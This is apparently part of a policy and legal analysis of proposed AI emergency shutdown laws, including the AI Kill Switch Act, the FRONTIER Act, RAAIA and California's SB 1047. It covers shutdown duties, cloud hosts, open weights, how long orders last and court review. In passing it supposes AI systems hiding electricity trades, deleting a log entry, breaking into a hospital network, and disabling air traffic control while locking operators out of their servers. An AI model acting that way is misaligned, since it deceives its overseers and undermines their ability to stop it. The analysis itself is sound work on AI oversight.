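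Cloud partners also make a shutdown order harder to carry out. A developer may train a model in one company's data centers and sell access to it through another's cloud. If the second company runs its own copy, the developer may need that company's engineers to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act binds a cloud host directly only if the host earns enough from the technology to count as a covered company. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to rely on the developer's contract with the host.

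When a developer cuts off a customer, that customer's own customers lose access too. Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that larger companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in their software. Some are already asking for shutdown rights in their contracts because they can't shut off a model that runs in someone else's data center. The developer can notify its account holders of an order, but a clinic whose scheduling program reaches the model through two other firms may find out only when the program stops.

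Finally, the company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill ties the audit to the confirmation and sets no deadline for it, so a company that never confirmed would not trigger the audit, though the Secretary could still investigate and issue subpoenas. Telemetry can show that the known servers have stopped, but showing that no forgotten copy is running elsewhere is much harder, because the inspectors would start from the same inventory that omitted it.

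### The duty to maintain a switch

The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to prevent some of these failures by making companies prepare. The Secretary would have to issue the rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. The bill doesn't specify how quickly the required controls must work or require anyone to test them, but the Secretary could add both requirements to the rule. Testing looks like the more valuable addition, because OpenAI had an automatic shutdown that didn't work in September.

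CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, would also publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies might have to comply with the binding rule three months before they saw those standards.

An official who can only leave a model running or turn it off completely may wait too long. The bill's graduated framework is meant to offer options in between. Suppose a model that buys electricity for a grid operator starts hiding some of its trades. The company could first reduce the model's computing power or slow it down, then block it from placing orders. If the problem continued, the company could move the work to an earlier version and shut the new one down. But the Secretary only has to consider the framework, so the final rule might leave it out.

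Bhargava reads the bill as leaving the government to decide whether to use these controls. However, the Secretary can't issue an order until an incident has occurred, so before then the company would decide whether to slow its model down, unless the rule itself required this.

An earlier version used as a fallback may share the new model's fault if the developer trained both in the same way, and it may lack protections against jailbreaks discovered since. A developer without spare chips would also have to shut down the new model before loading the old one, leaving customers with neither in the meantime. A backup that doesn't use AI, such as a trained human dispatcher, avoids the shared fault but may handle far less work. Bhargava expects opposition to the duty partly because shutdown functions are costly to build and existing products often lack them.

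### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train such a model. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol, with limited redactions, describing when it would carry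 out a full shutdown. The bill therefore dealt expressly with training, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention, and its duty began before the model had earned any money.

California's SB 1047 gave no state official an emergency power. The Attorney General could sue for an injunction. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation.

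SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud providers, to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer had enough computing power to train a covered model. A shutdown order to a developer could still fail if its host didn't cooperate, but this requirement would at least have ensured that the host could shut down the developer's resources.

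#### The dispute over open weights

Critics feared that the shutdown duty would end the publication of model weights, because no developer can promise to shut down copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later switch off.

The final text largely answered this objection by limiting the duty to copies "controlled by a developer". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise describes a duty to be able to turn off models that companies "directly control". Someone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them. But another clause barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause "critical harm". Future of Life Institute's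 *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) summarises this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous actions. An open-weight developer had to judge this risk correctly before publication, because it could not correct a mistake by switching the model off, as the developer of a hosted model could.

Earlier versions of the bill let developers avoid the shutdown duty by establishing that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee proposed removing that exemption, and the final bill didn't contain it.

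#### The veto

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. He thought covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe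 before acting. He didn't mention the shutdown duty or open weights.

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really thought the bill was not comprehensive enough, and noted the heavy lobbying against it. Whatever Newsom's motive, part of his stated objection also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses a $100 million threshold too. The House bill takes some account of use, since it exempts purely non-commercial use and requires the Secretary to consider how companies deploy their systems. But unless the Secretary narrowed the definitions, a covered company would have to maintain a switch even for a large model that did only basic work. The objection has less force against emergency orders than against this permanent duty, because an order would affect basic functions only after something had gone wrong.

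### Copies that nobody can recall

Neither SB 1047 nor the House bills could recall copies of a model that had been published or stolen. Supporters of a shutdown duty can reply that most people use the strongest models through hosted services, so stopping those services would end most use. Stopping them works well against a danger that grows with the number of users, or against a fault in the hosted service itself.

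A shutdown order works badly when a single running copy of a model is enough to cause harm. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the model, though running it comfortably would take a few more. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 25 costs $50 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford. SB 1047's duty on cloud operators wouldn't have helped much, because it applied only to customers with enough computing power to train a covered model.

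### The switch as a target

The essay in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The essay says that researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit this access. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published that year, let users encrypt their messages and block the government's access. The example instead suggests that a control required by law may fail against the people it is meant to control.

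The essay also acknowledges that the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while an AI switch threatens the availability of a service. An attacker who gained control of the switch could turn the model off but wouldn't necessarily learn anything from it.

Developers can already turn off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to keep that ability but wouldn't give CISA its own way to shut models down remotely. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch".

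Still, a central switch concentrates risk. Control Room refuses all requests from frontier research jobs if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, so an intruder can't keep a model running by disabling it. But an intruder could halt all of that research by attacking one system. Even without an attack, a switch that worked 99.9 percent of the time would interrupt the model for nearly nine hours a year. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that more easily than a water utility, so requiring the same design everywhere would be a mistake.

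*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay by a group of lawyers and technologists, opens with an imagined attack in which an AI system disables air traffic control and locks its operators out of their own servers. The essay argues that a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new risks for infrastructure. The scenario is a better reason to put the switch somewhere the model can't reach, perhaps with the data center's operator, than to have no switch.

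As alternatives, the lawyers and technologists propose rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, while CyberScoop's essay proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These measures would make an emergency less likely, and some would limit the damage, but officials would still need a way to stop a model that was already causing harm.

CyberScoop's essay also raises the concern that foreign governments might not run American AI agents if developers had to keep a remote shutdown switch ready. The concern is reasonable, but foreign users lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June without any such requirement, so they have reason to fear a government-ordered shutdown whether or not Congress requires a switch.

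### Hospitals, banks and the armed forces

In the press statement that Nextgov quotes, Lieu justified the bill by pointing out that AI systems are starting to execute financial transactions, control transportation and take part in cyber defence. A sudden shutdown could also do the most damage in these areas. If a bank's fraud checks depend on a model, an order to shut down the model would force the bank to either stop payments or let them through unchecked.

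SB 1047 would have required developers to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account, as appropriate, when carrying out a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider that risk earlier, when writing the annual rule on technical capability. By the time of a shutdown, the Secretary's information about who uses the model could therefore be nearly a year old.

The House bill gives military users no special protection, and the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't have to consult the Secretary of Defense before giving an order. SB 1047, by contrast, exempted products and services where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. An order under the House bill could spare military accounts, but only if the officials drafting it knew which ones mattered.

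Supporters can answer that any hospital or bank relying on a model needs a backup anyway, because cloud services can fail on their own. But an ordinary backup plan may assume that other institutions are still working. If every hospital in a city used the same model, an order would disrupt all of them at once, and they couldn't plan to send patients to one another. A few hours' warning would let them bring in extra staff. The Secretary could safely give that warning if the model had concealed something minor, but probably not if it was carrying out a cyberattack.

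## How long an order lasts

A hospital might manage without an AI model for a few hours but not for months. A statute can limit the length of an order against a company, the length of a declared emergency during which officials may issue many orders, or, through a sunset clause, its own duration. The FRONTIER Act limits the length of an order, and RAAIA limits the length of a declared emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act does not limit either, and neither House bill has a sunset clause.

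### The FRONTIER Act's two stages

Under the FRONTIER Act, the first order is provisional and lapses no later than 45 days after the company receives it. It ends sooner if the Secretary of Commerce replaces it with a final order. If the company asks for a hearing within 10 days, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the request, unless the 45-day limit comes first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives only the 45-day limit, but the order can lapse well before then. For example, if a company asked for a hearing on day 1 and got its ruling on day 5, the order would lapse on day 12 unless a final order replaced it first.

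The Secretary therefore has a reason not to rule too quickly, since the ruling leaves only a week to issue a final order. Waiting too long is worse, because the Secretary can't issue a final order while a hearing request is pending. The Secretary has 30 days to rule, but if no ruling ever came, the provisional order would lapse on day 45 with nothing to replace it.

A final order lasts 90 days from the date of issue. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary. Each renewal needs a new written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, made before the order lapses and based on the facts at that time. The facts don't have to be new, so it is enough that the model is still as dangerous as it was three months earlier. The company gets no second hearing under the bill, but it can challenge a renewal in court.

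A missed deadline could be very hard to repair. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and the bill bars a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the Secretary signed a renewal a day late, the company could put the model back into service, and the Secretary might have to wait for something new to go wrong. The "exclusive means" clause would stop other officials from using another law to fill the gap. The bar on second orders is useful because it prevents the Secretary from issuing one 45-day order after another without ever making the full finding. Congress could keep the bar but allow a short grace period for a final order that lapses by mistake.

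The Secretary must rescind all or part of an order early if the company meets the conditions written into it, or if lifting it would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Because meeting the conditions is enough on its own, an official who wrote them carelessly might have to lift an order while the model was still dangerous. The company can apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so the order would presumably stay in force. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application that rests on the same facts.

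### Orders without an end date

Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for renewing or rescinding them. If the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't answer a company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request counts as refused and the order continues. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order eventually ends if a hearing request goes unanswered.

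The Secretary could write an end date into an order, and could presumably withdraw the order, since agencies can usually reverse their own decisions. A company might argue that a long shutdown is no longer proportionate to an old incident. But the bill requires the action to be proportionate when the Secretary orders it, and doesn't require anyone to check later whether it still is.

The lack of an end date could also work against the government. The bill lets the Secretary order a company to "take action", such as shutting a model down, but doesn't expressly forbid the company from restarting it. A company that shut its model down, confirmed this and passed the audit might argue that it had obeyed the order and could restart the model a few days later. A careful Secretary would forbid a restart in the order itself.

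An open-ended order can still be short, as Lutnick's 18-day restriction on Anthropic was, but its length depends on the official who issued it.

According to Mowshowitz, RAAIA lets the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. His summary mentions no separate limit on individual measures, so a suspension could last as long as the emergency. The two-month limit Green-Lowe described applies only when the agency's administrator acts without the president. The Center for AI Policy's announcement of RAIA gives no time limit.

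### A suspension on the calendar

Suppose all three proposals were law and an official suspended the same model on Monday, March 1, 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company asks for a hearing on March 5, the Secretary upholds the provisional order on March 31, and a final order follows on April 5. Under RAAIA, the president declares a one-year emergency on March 1. The table shows who must act after March 1 to keep the model suspended.

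| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | RAAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 (March 11, 2027) | Nobody, because the provisional order is still running | Nobody | Nobody |
| Day 50 (April 20, 2027) | The Secretary of Commerce, with a final order before April 7 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Day 140 (July 19, 2027) | The Secretary, with a renewal before July 4 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Day 400 (April 4, 2028) | The Secretary, with further renewals before October 2, December 31 and March 30 | Nobody | Congress, with an extension by about March 1, 2028 |

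By day 400 the Secretary of Commerce would have made five full findings against the model. The same person could make all five, and Congress would only receive notice. The first renewal deadline falls on Sunday, July 4, and the department could lose its authority if it misses that deadline during the holiday weekend.

RAAIA's dates would change if the administrator acted first. According to Green-Lowe, the president would have to approve by about May 1. If the one-year limit ran from a declaration made around that date, the suspension could last past day 400 without a vote in Congress.

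### The theory of time limits

If an order has an end date, officials have to justify extending it, rather than the company having to persuade them to lift it. This matters because the first order may rest on a few hours of confused evidence, and officials have little incentive to look for their own mistakes.

The value of a second review depends on how often it releases dangerous models and how much damage they would cause. Suppose officials suspend the 59 models in the earlier false-alarm example, 50 of them harmless and nine dangerous. A review at day 45 releases 80 percent of the harmless models and, by mistake, 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If keeping each model suspended would cost another $1 billion, releasing 40 harmless models saves $40 billion. But the review also releases 0.9 dangerous models on average. If each of those would cause $100 billion in damage, the expected loss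 is $90 billion, and the review does more harm than good. If only one dangerous model in 20 would cause that much damage, the expected loss is $4.5 billion, and the review is worth holding.

Bruce Ackerman (2004), a law professor at Yale, made time limits central to *The Emergency Constitution*, his plan for governing after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A majority vote could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

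Ackerman thought a simple majority would not be enough, because it could keep extending an emergency forever. He gave the example of Israel, which had been in an official state of emergency since its founding. A declaration there lasts at most a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it indefinitely. If each extension required a larger majority than the last, a president who knew this would use the powers more cautiously. A governing party couldn't easily campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency depended on opposition votes. Legislators who had supported the first extensions could later vote no without looking weak on terrorism.

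The Roman Republic was stricter, appointing dictators for no more than six months and never renewing the term. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 of them in three centuries, and none broke the rule. He didn't recommend copying the Roman system, because it would replace a modern country's most experienced leaders just as a crisis began.

If Congress applied Ackerman's plan to the March 2027 suspension, with a first extension of two months, the suspension would need a majority vote by March 8 to continue. Keeping the model suspended on day 140 would take a 70 percent vote, and keeping it suspended on day 400 would take a fourth 80 percent vote. Twenty-one senators could then end the suspension by voting against an extension, even if the model could still help someone make a pathogen.

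Ackerman was writing about mass detention after an attack that frightened the public but did not threaten the state's survival. He expected the need for reassurance to fade, while each extra month in detention did more harm to innocent people. Suspending an AI model also does more harm the longer it lasts, because customers leave and the model becomes obsolete, but the company loses only money. The danger from the model, unlike the public's need for reassurance, may not fade. His plan would fit RAAIA's general moratorium better than an order against one model, because the developer would need to lobby only a fifth of the Senate.

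Tribe and Gudridge (2004) were wary of the whole approach. Their reply in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised talk of leaving the Constitution behind in emergencies, even when the aim was to protect it from distortion.

### Routine renewals

American experience gives good reason to fear that renewals will become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it continues. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran this way for more than four decades. A panel of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held a hearing on the Act in 2023 under the title *Never-Ending Emergencies*.

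Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, made a similar complaint about the COVID-19 emergency when it was almost three years old. In *Pandemic is Over Act*, a speech to the House, Obernolte (2023) argued that the executive branch is expected to "return that authority to the people when it is no longer needed". He pointed out that Congress had met hundreds of times since the declaration. CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records that Congress ended the emergency by statute that April. The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless let the executive renew an AI order without asking Congress.

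Under H.R. 3908, a bill before the U.S. Congress, a newly declared national emergency would initially last for 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. Only days when the chambers meet count, so this period could last well over a month.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that its renewals require a reasoned finding, while the National Emergencies Act requires only a notice. Emergency orders to power plants are a closer comparison because renewing them also requires a new finding. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open for 90 days, just before its planned closure, and renewed the order in August and November. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that the administration's use of emergency orders to override plant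 retirements rests on "shaky legal ground" and threatens to change energy production for the long term. The department kept the plant open despite having to make a new finding every 90 days, but each renewal gave opponents a new decision to challenge.

A deadline has more effect when someone other than the official who issued the order has to approve an extension. In September 2025 President Trump's emergency order over Washington's police ended after 30 days, because only Congress could extend it. But PBS reported in *Trump's emergency order for DC is set to expire* that the National Guard and some other federal agencies would continue their deployment, with no clear end date. Officials had let one power lapse and continued under others, which the FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause would make harder to do with an AI model.

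### Dangers that outlast the deadline

A model can be just as dangerous after a 90-day suspension as it was before, though some dangers shrink in that time. Defenders can use the suspension to repair software flaws of the kind a model is good at finding, but there may be nothing comparable to repair if the model can guide someone through making a pathogen. A suspended model also causes no new incidents, so the evidence against it gets older even if the risk stays the same. The FRONTIER Act handles this reasonably well, because a renewal can rest on old facts that are still true.

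RAAIA limits an emergency to one year, although it also warns, in a clause Mowshowitz quotes, that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. Its permit system makes the limit less risky, because the agency could keep a dangerous model off the market after the emergency ended by refusing it a permit. Rep. Trahan's office describes no comparable power in the FRONTIER Act to ban a model permanently. The Secretary of Commerce would have to keep renewing a temporary order for as long as the model stayed dangerous.

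Under an existing law on chemical-plant security, as the website CustomsMobile reproduces it from the U.S. Code, an emergency order ends automatically if officials haven't finished reviewing it 30 days after a petition. The order stays in force if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that the imminent threat continues. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the same statute, the Homeland Security Act, but it would let an order continue when the Secretary fails to answer.

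The chemical-security programme also had a sunset clause. Congress let the programme expire in July 2023, and the department lost its emergency power over the plants along with the rest of the programme. A sunset clause in an AI law would make Congress revisit definitions that may quickly become outdated, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the law could also expire during an emergency because Congress was deadlocked over something unrelated. Congress could reduce that risk by letting existing orders run until their own end dates. This would work for the FRONTIER Act, but orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would need end dates first.

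## Court review and constitutional limits

Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date, so a company that can't persuade the Secretary of Homeland Security to lift one has to go to court. It could do so immediately, whereas the FRONTIER Act keeps most challenges out of court until the Secretary of Commerce issues a final order, which may come more than a month after the model goes offline.

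### Challenging an order from Homeland Security

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours after an order is issued to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can also ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, but it must file within 60 days of the order, not of the refusal. For an order issued on March 1, 2027, the petition would be due by March 3 and the court filing by April 30.

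The bill doesn't require the company to petition the Secretary before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a party can normally skip an agency's internal appeal unless a statute requires it, or an agency rule requires it and suspends the decision in the meantime. Petitioning might delay the company's lawsuit, by five days at most, because courts usually treat an order as not final for a party that has asked the agency to reconsider it.

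The bill has no rule on stays, so the ordinary test would apply. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider how likely the company is to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. A company would have the best chance of getting a stay after a minor incident that was already over, such as a coding assistant deleting a log entry. If the model had broken into a hospital network the day before, few judges would let the company switch it back on before they heard the case.

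The bill doesn't set a standard of review either, so the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, would fill that gap too. It tells courts to set aside decisions that are arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might face, takes the meaning of "arbitrary" from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). Under that case, a decision is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress didn't intend, or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. The Secretary doesn't have to give the company any explanation, but a careful Secretary would still write the reasons down, because judges can't easily uphold reasoning they haven't seen.

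A company that missed the 60-day deadline might still be able to challenge the order if the government sued to enforce it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in enforcement cases don't have to accept an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has clearly told them to. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such instruction.

### Challenging an order from Commerce

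A developer that receives a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act first seeks review within the Commerce Department. It has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from the application to hold one and decide. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, but must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, the Secretary's burden would be light.

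Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. In the earlier example, the Secretary issued a provisional order on March 1 and a final order on April 5, so the developer would wait 35 days for review on other grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the developer would never get that review, even though the model might have been offline for 45 days. The sponsors' summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the hearing and the court review but leaves out this restriction.

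A developer in a hurry could choose not to apply for a hearing, because the Secretary can issue a final order once the 10 days have passed without an application. But the developer would lose its guaranteed chance to see the evidence, and the Secretary could still wait to issue the final order until the provisional one had nearly expired.

The constitutional exception covers claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether the exception covers a developer that accepts the law but argues that the Secretary applied it unconstitutionally to one model. The developer could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims from court because its language was not clear enough. The exception refers to "a court of the United States", so a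 California developer might be able to bring such a claim in a federal court in California.

All other challenges go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of filing and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for a ruling. Either side has 30 days after the ruling to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A final order lasts only 90 days and might expire before the judge decides. Courts can still rule on a dispute that ends too soon to be fully litigated and is likely to recur. If the order were renewed, the developer could also challenge the renewal.

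The clauses on stays contradict each other. One provides that filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which suggests an ordinary power to grant a stay. The next permits a stay of a final order only when the judge finds the order arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A judge normally grants a stay because the challenger will probably win, but on a literal reading of the second clause, the developer would have to prove the order unlawful before getting one. Congress could fix this by letting the court stay an order that is likely to be unlawful.

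Disobeying the order and contesting it later is risky. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from disputing a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls because sellers accused of overcharging could have challenged the prices earlier in a special court. That reasoning doesn't apply to provisional orders, since the developer has had no earlier chance at ordinary review, yet anyone who wilfully violates one still faces prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a deportation case, the Court held that the government can't base a conviction on an administrative decision if the defendant had no meaningful way to get a court to review it. An executive who kept a model running during the first weeks, while the order was still provisional, would have a good argument under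 *Mendoza-Lopez*.

Developers could sue immediately if an official bypassed the emergency section and used another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would improve on the law Lutnick used in June, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's reason, which could be difficult if the official gave no reason, as in Lutnick's first letter.

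### RAAIA's judges and its severability clause

Under RAAIA, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law, three randomly selected human "AI Judges" would decide each permit application within 60 days, according to Mowshowitz. A permanent appeals board could then consider the case afresh, and after that the company could go to court. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here is to release a dangerous model. The objection is weaker in an emergency, when the model is already off while the company appeals.

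His account describes no separate appeal against emergency measures, so the general rules for court review would probably apply. The president makes the emergency declaration, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could therefore argue that the president had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the decision was arbitrary. It could bring more kinds of claims against the officials who carried out the decision.

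The model law also limits court review of the agency's rules. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a court could weaken the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so wouldn't pose major security risks or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Few companies could prove that a new kind of system poses no major risk, so most would have to argue that the administrator exceeded the agency's authority.

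A severability clause usually directs courts to strike any part of a statute they find unconstitutional and keep the rest. RAAIA's clause keeps the rest only where that would help reduce major security risks. It also directs courts to "amend" an invalid provision, rather than strike it, so that the provision reduces those risks as far as the Constitution permits.

Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic of the model law, mocked the clause as a claim that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz also disliked the clause at first, but then defended it. He pointed out that the first change could cause more of the law to be struck down, not less. On the second, he imagined that the Supreme Court had rejected the health-insurance mandate in 2012 because it wasn't a tax. He thought it would have been sensible for the Court to turn the mandate into a tax if Congress had authorised it to do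 so.

He is right about the first change, but the second probably wouldn't work. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to rewrite statutes to save them, including in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), because writing laws is Congress's job. If a court found that RAAIA's power to seize weights needed a prompt hearing, the judges could add one only by deciding how many days the government gets, who presides and what evidence the company sees. The AI Kill Switch Act has no severability clause, and Rep. Trahan's office lists none in the other House bill. Without one, a court that struck down a provision would ask whether the rest of the law could work alone and whether Congress would have wanted it to.

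### Technical and secret evidence

Judges defer to agencies on some questions, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must use their own judgment about what a statute means. Mark and Scher note that courts may still give weight to an agency's interpretation if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned. A judge would therefore decide independently whether an "impending" risk can be five years away, or whether a model that has escaped onto the internet is still in "structured testing".

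Courts defer much more to agencies' scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. Suppose Commerce estimates a 5 percent chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer's own tests suggest 0.1 percent. An order based on the department's estimate would survive if the department had examined the developer's tests and given a sensible reason for discounting them, even if the judge found the developer more convincing. If the department had ignored the tests, the judge might well strike the order down.

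This deference depends on an agency's expertise, so CISA could expect less of it in a case about a biological virus than in one about a hacked network. If the Secretary of Commerce had published methods for assessing catastrophic risk, a judge could also check whether the department had followed them. This check protects developers, but it gives a Secretary who fears litigation a reason to publish no methods, which the FRONTIER Act allows.

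Secret evidence is hard to handle in a hearing because a company can't answer an allegation it hasn't seen. The FRONTIER Act's hearing clause entitles the developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied" and makes no exception for classified material. Elsewhere the bill lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex, so a developer could argue that the omission was deliberate. The Secretary might have to share the classified material with lawyers who hold security clearances or build the case without it. The second option might not be possible if the main evidence was an intercepted message about a plan to steal the model's weights.

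Homeland Security's bill doesn't address the problem of classified evidence, so the constitutional minimum would matter more. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site. It held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. Ten years earlier, in *Jifry v. FAA*, the same court had allowed the government to revoke foreign pilots' certificates based on classified evidence that only the judges could examine. An AI company in that position would have to rely on judges with no technical training to find errors that its own engineers would have caught.

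### Acting first and hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. (Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the tests are the same.) Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest; the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure; and the government's interest, including the burden of the extra procedure.

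In urgent cases, the government can act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let the government withdraw a dangerous model's licence on the same principle, but only with evidence of an impending emergency. They contrast this with *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault.

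An emergency AI order most resembles the orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which federal inspectors could use to shut down a dangerous mine immediately. The Court upheld that power partly because the statute set out criteria for using it and gave the operator a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court has set no fixed deadline for a hearing to count as prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it found New York's procedure too slow for a racehorse trainer suspended for 15 days, since the state could take 30 days after the hearing to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official, but a grand jury had already indicted him.

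The FRONTIER Act's 30 days might therefore survive, though no independent body would have checked the evidence as the grand jury did in *Mallen*. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point because it gives the company no hearing on the order, no right to see evidence, and possibly no answer to its petition. Immediate access to the D.C. Circuit partly makes up for this. But the Secretary could issue an order weeks after an incident had ended, when there had been time for a hearing and the emergency exception would be hard to justify.

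An order to pause training is the easiest to defend. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money already spent might create one. They cite *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a lecturer on a one-year contract had no constitutional claim to a second year. They advise Congress to define when a developer's entitlement begins, but that advice is aimed at licensing, and neither House bill requires a licence to train. A developer halfway through a run already owns the code and partly trained weights, so it has a better claim than the lecturer did. But it can save a checkpoint and resume later, and a hearing after the pause could undo much of the harm.

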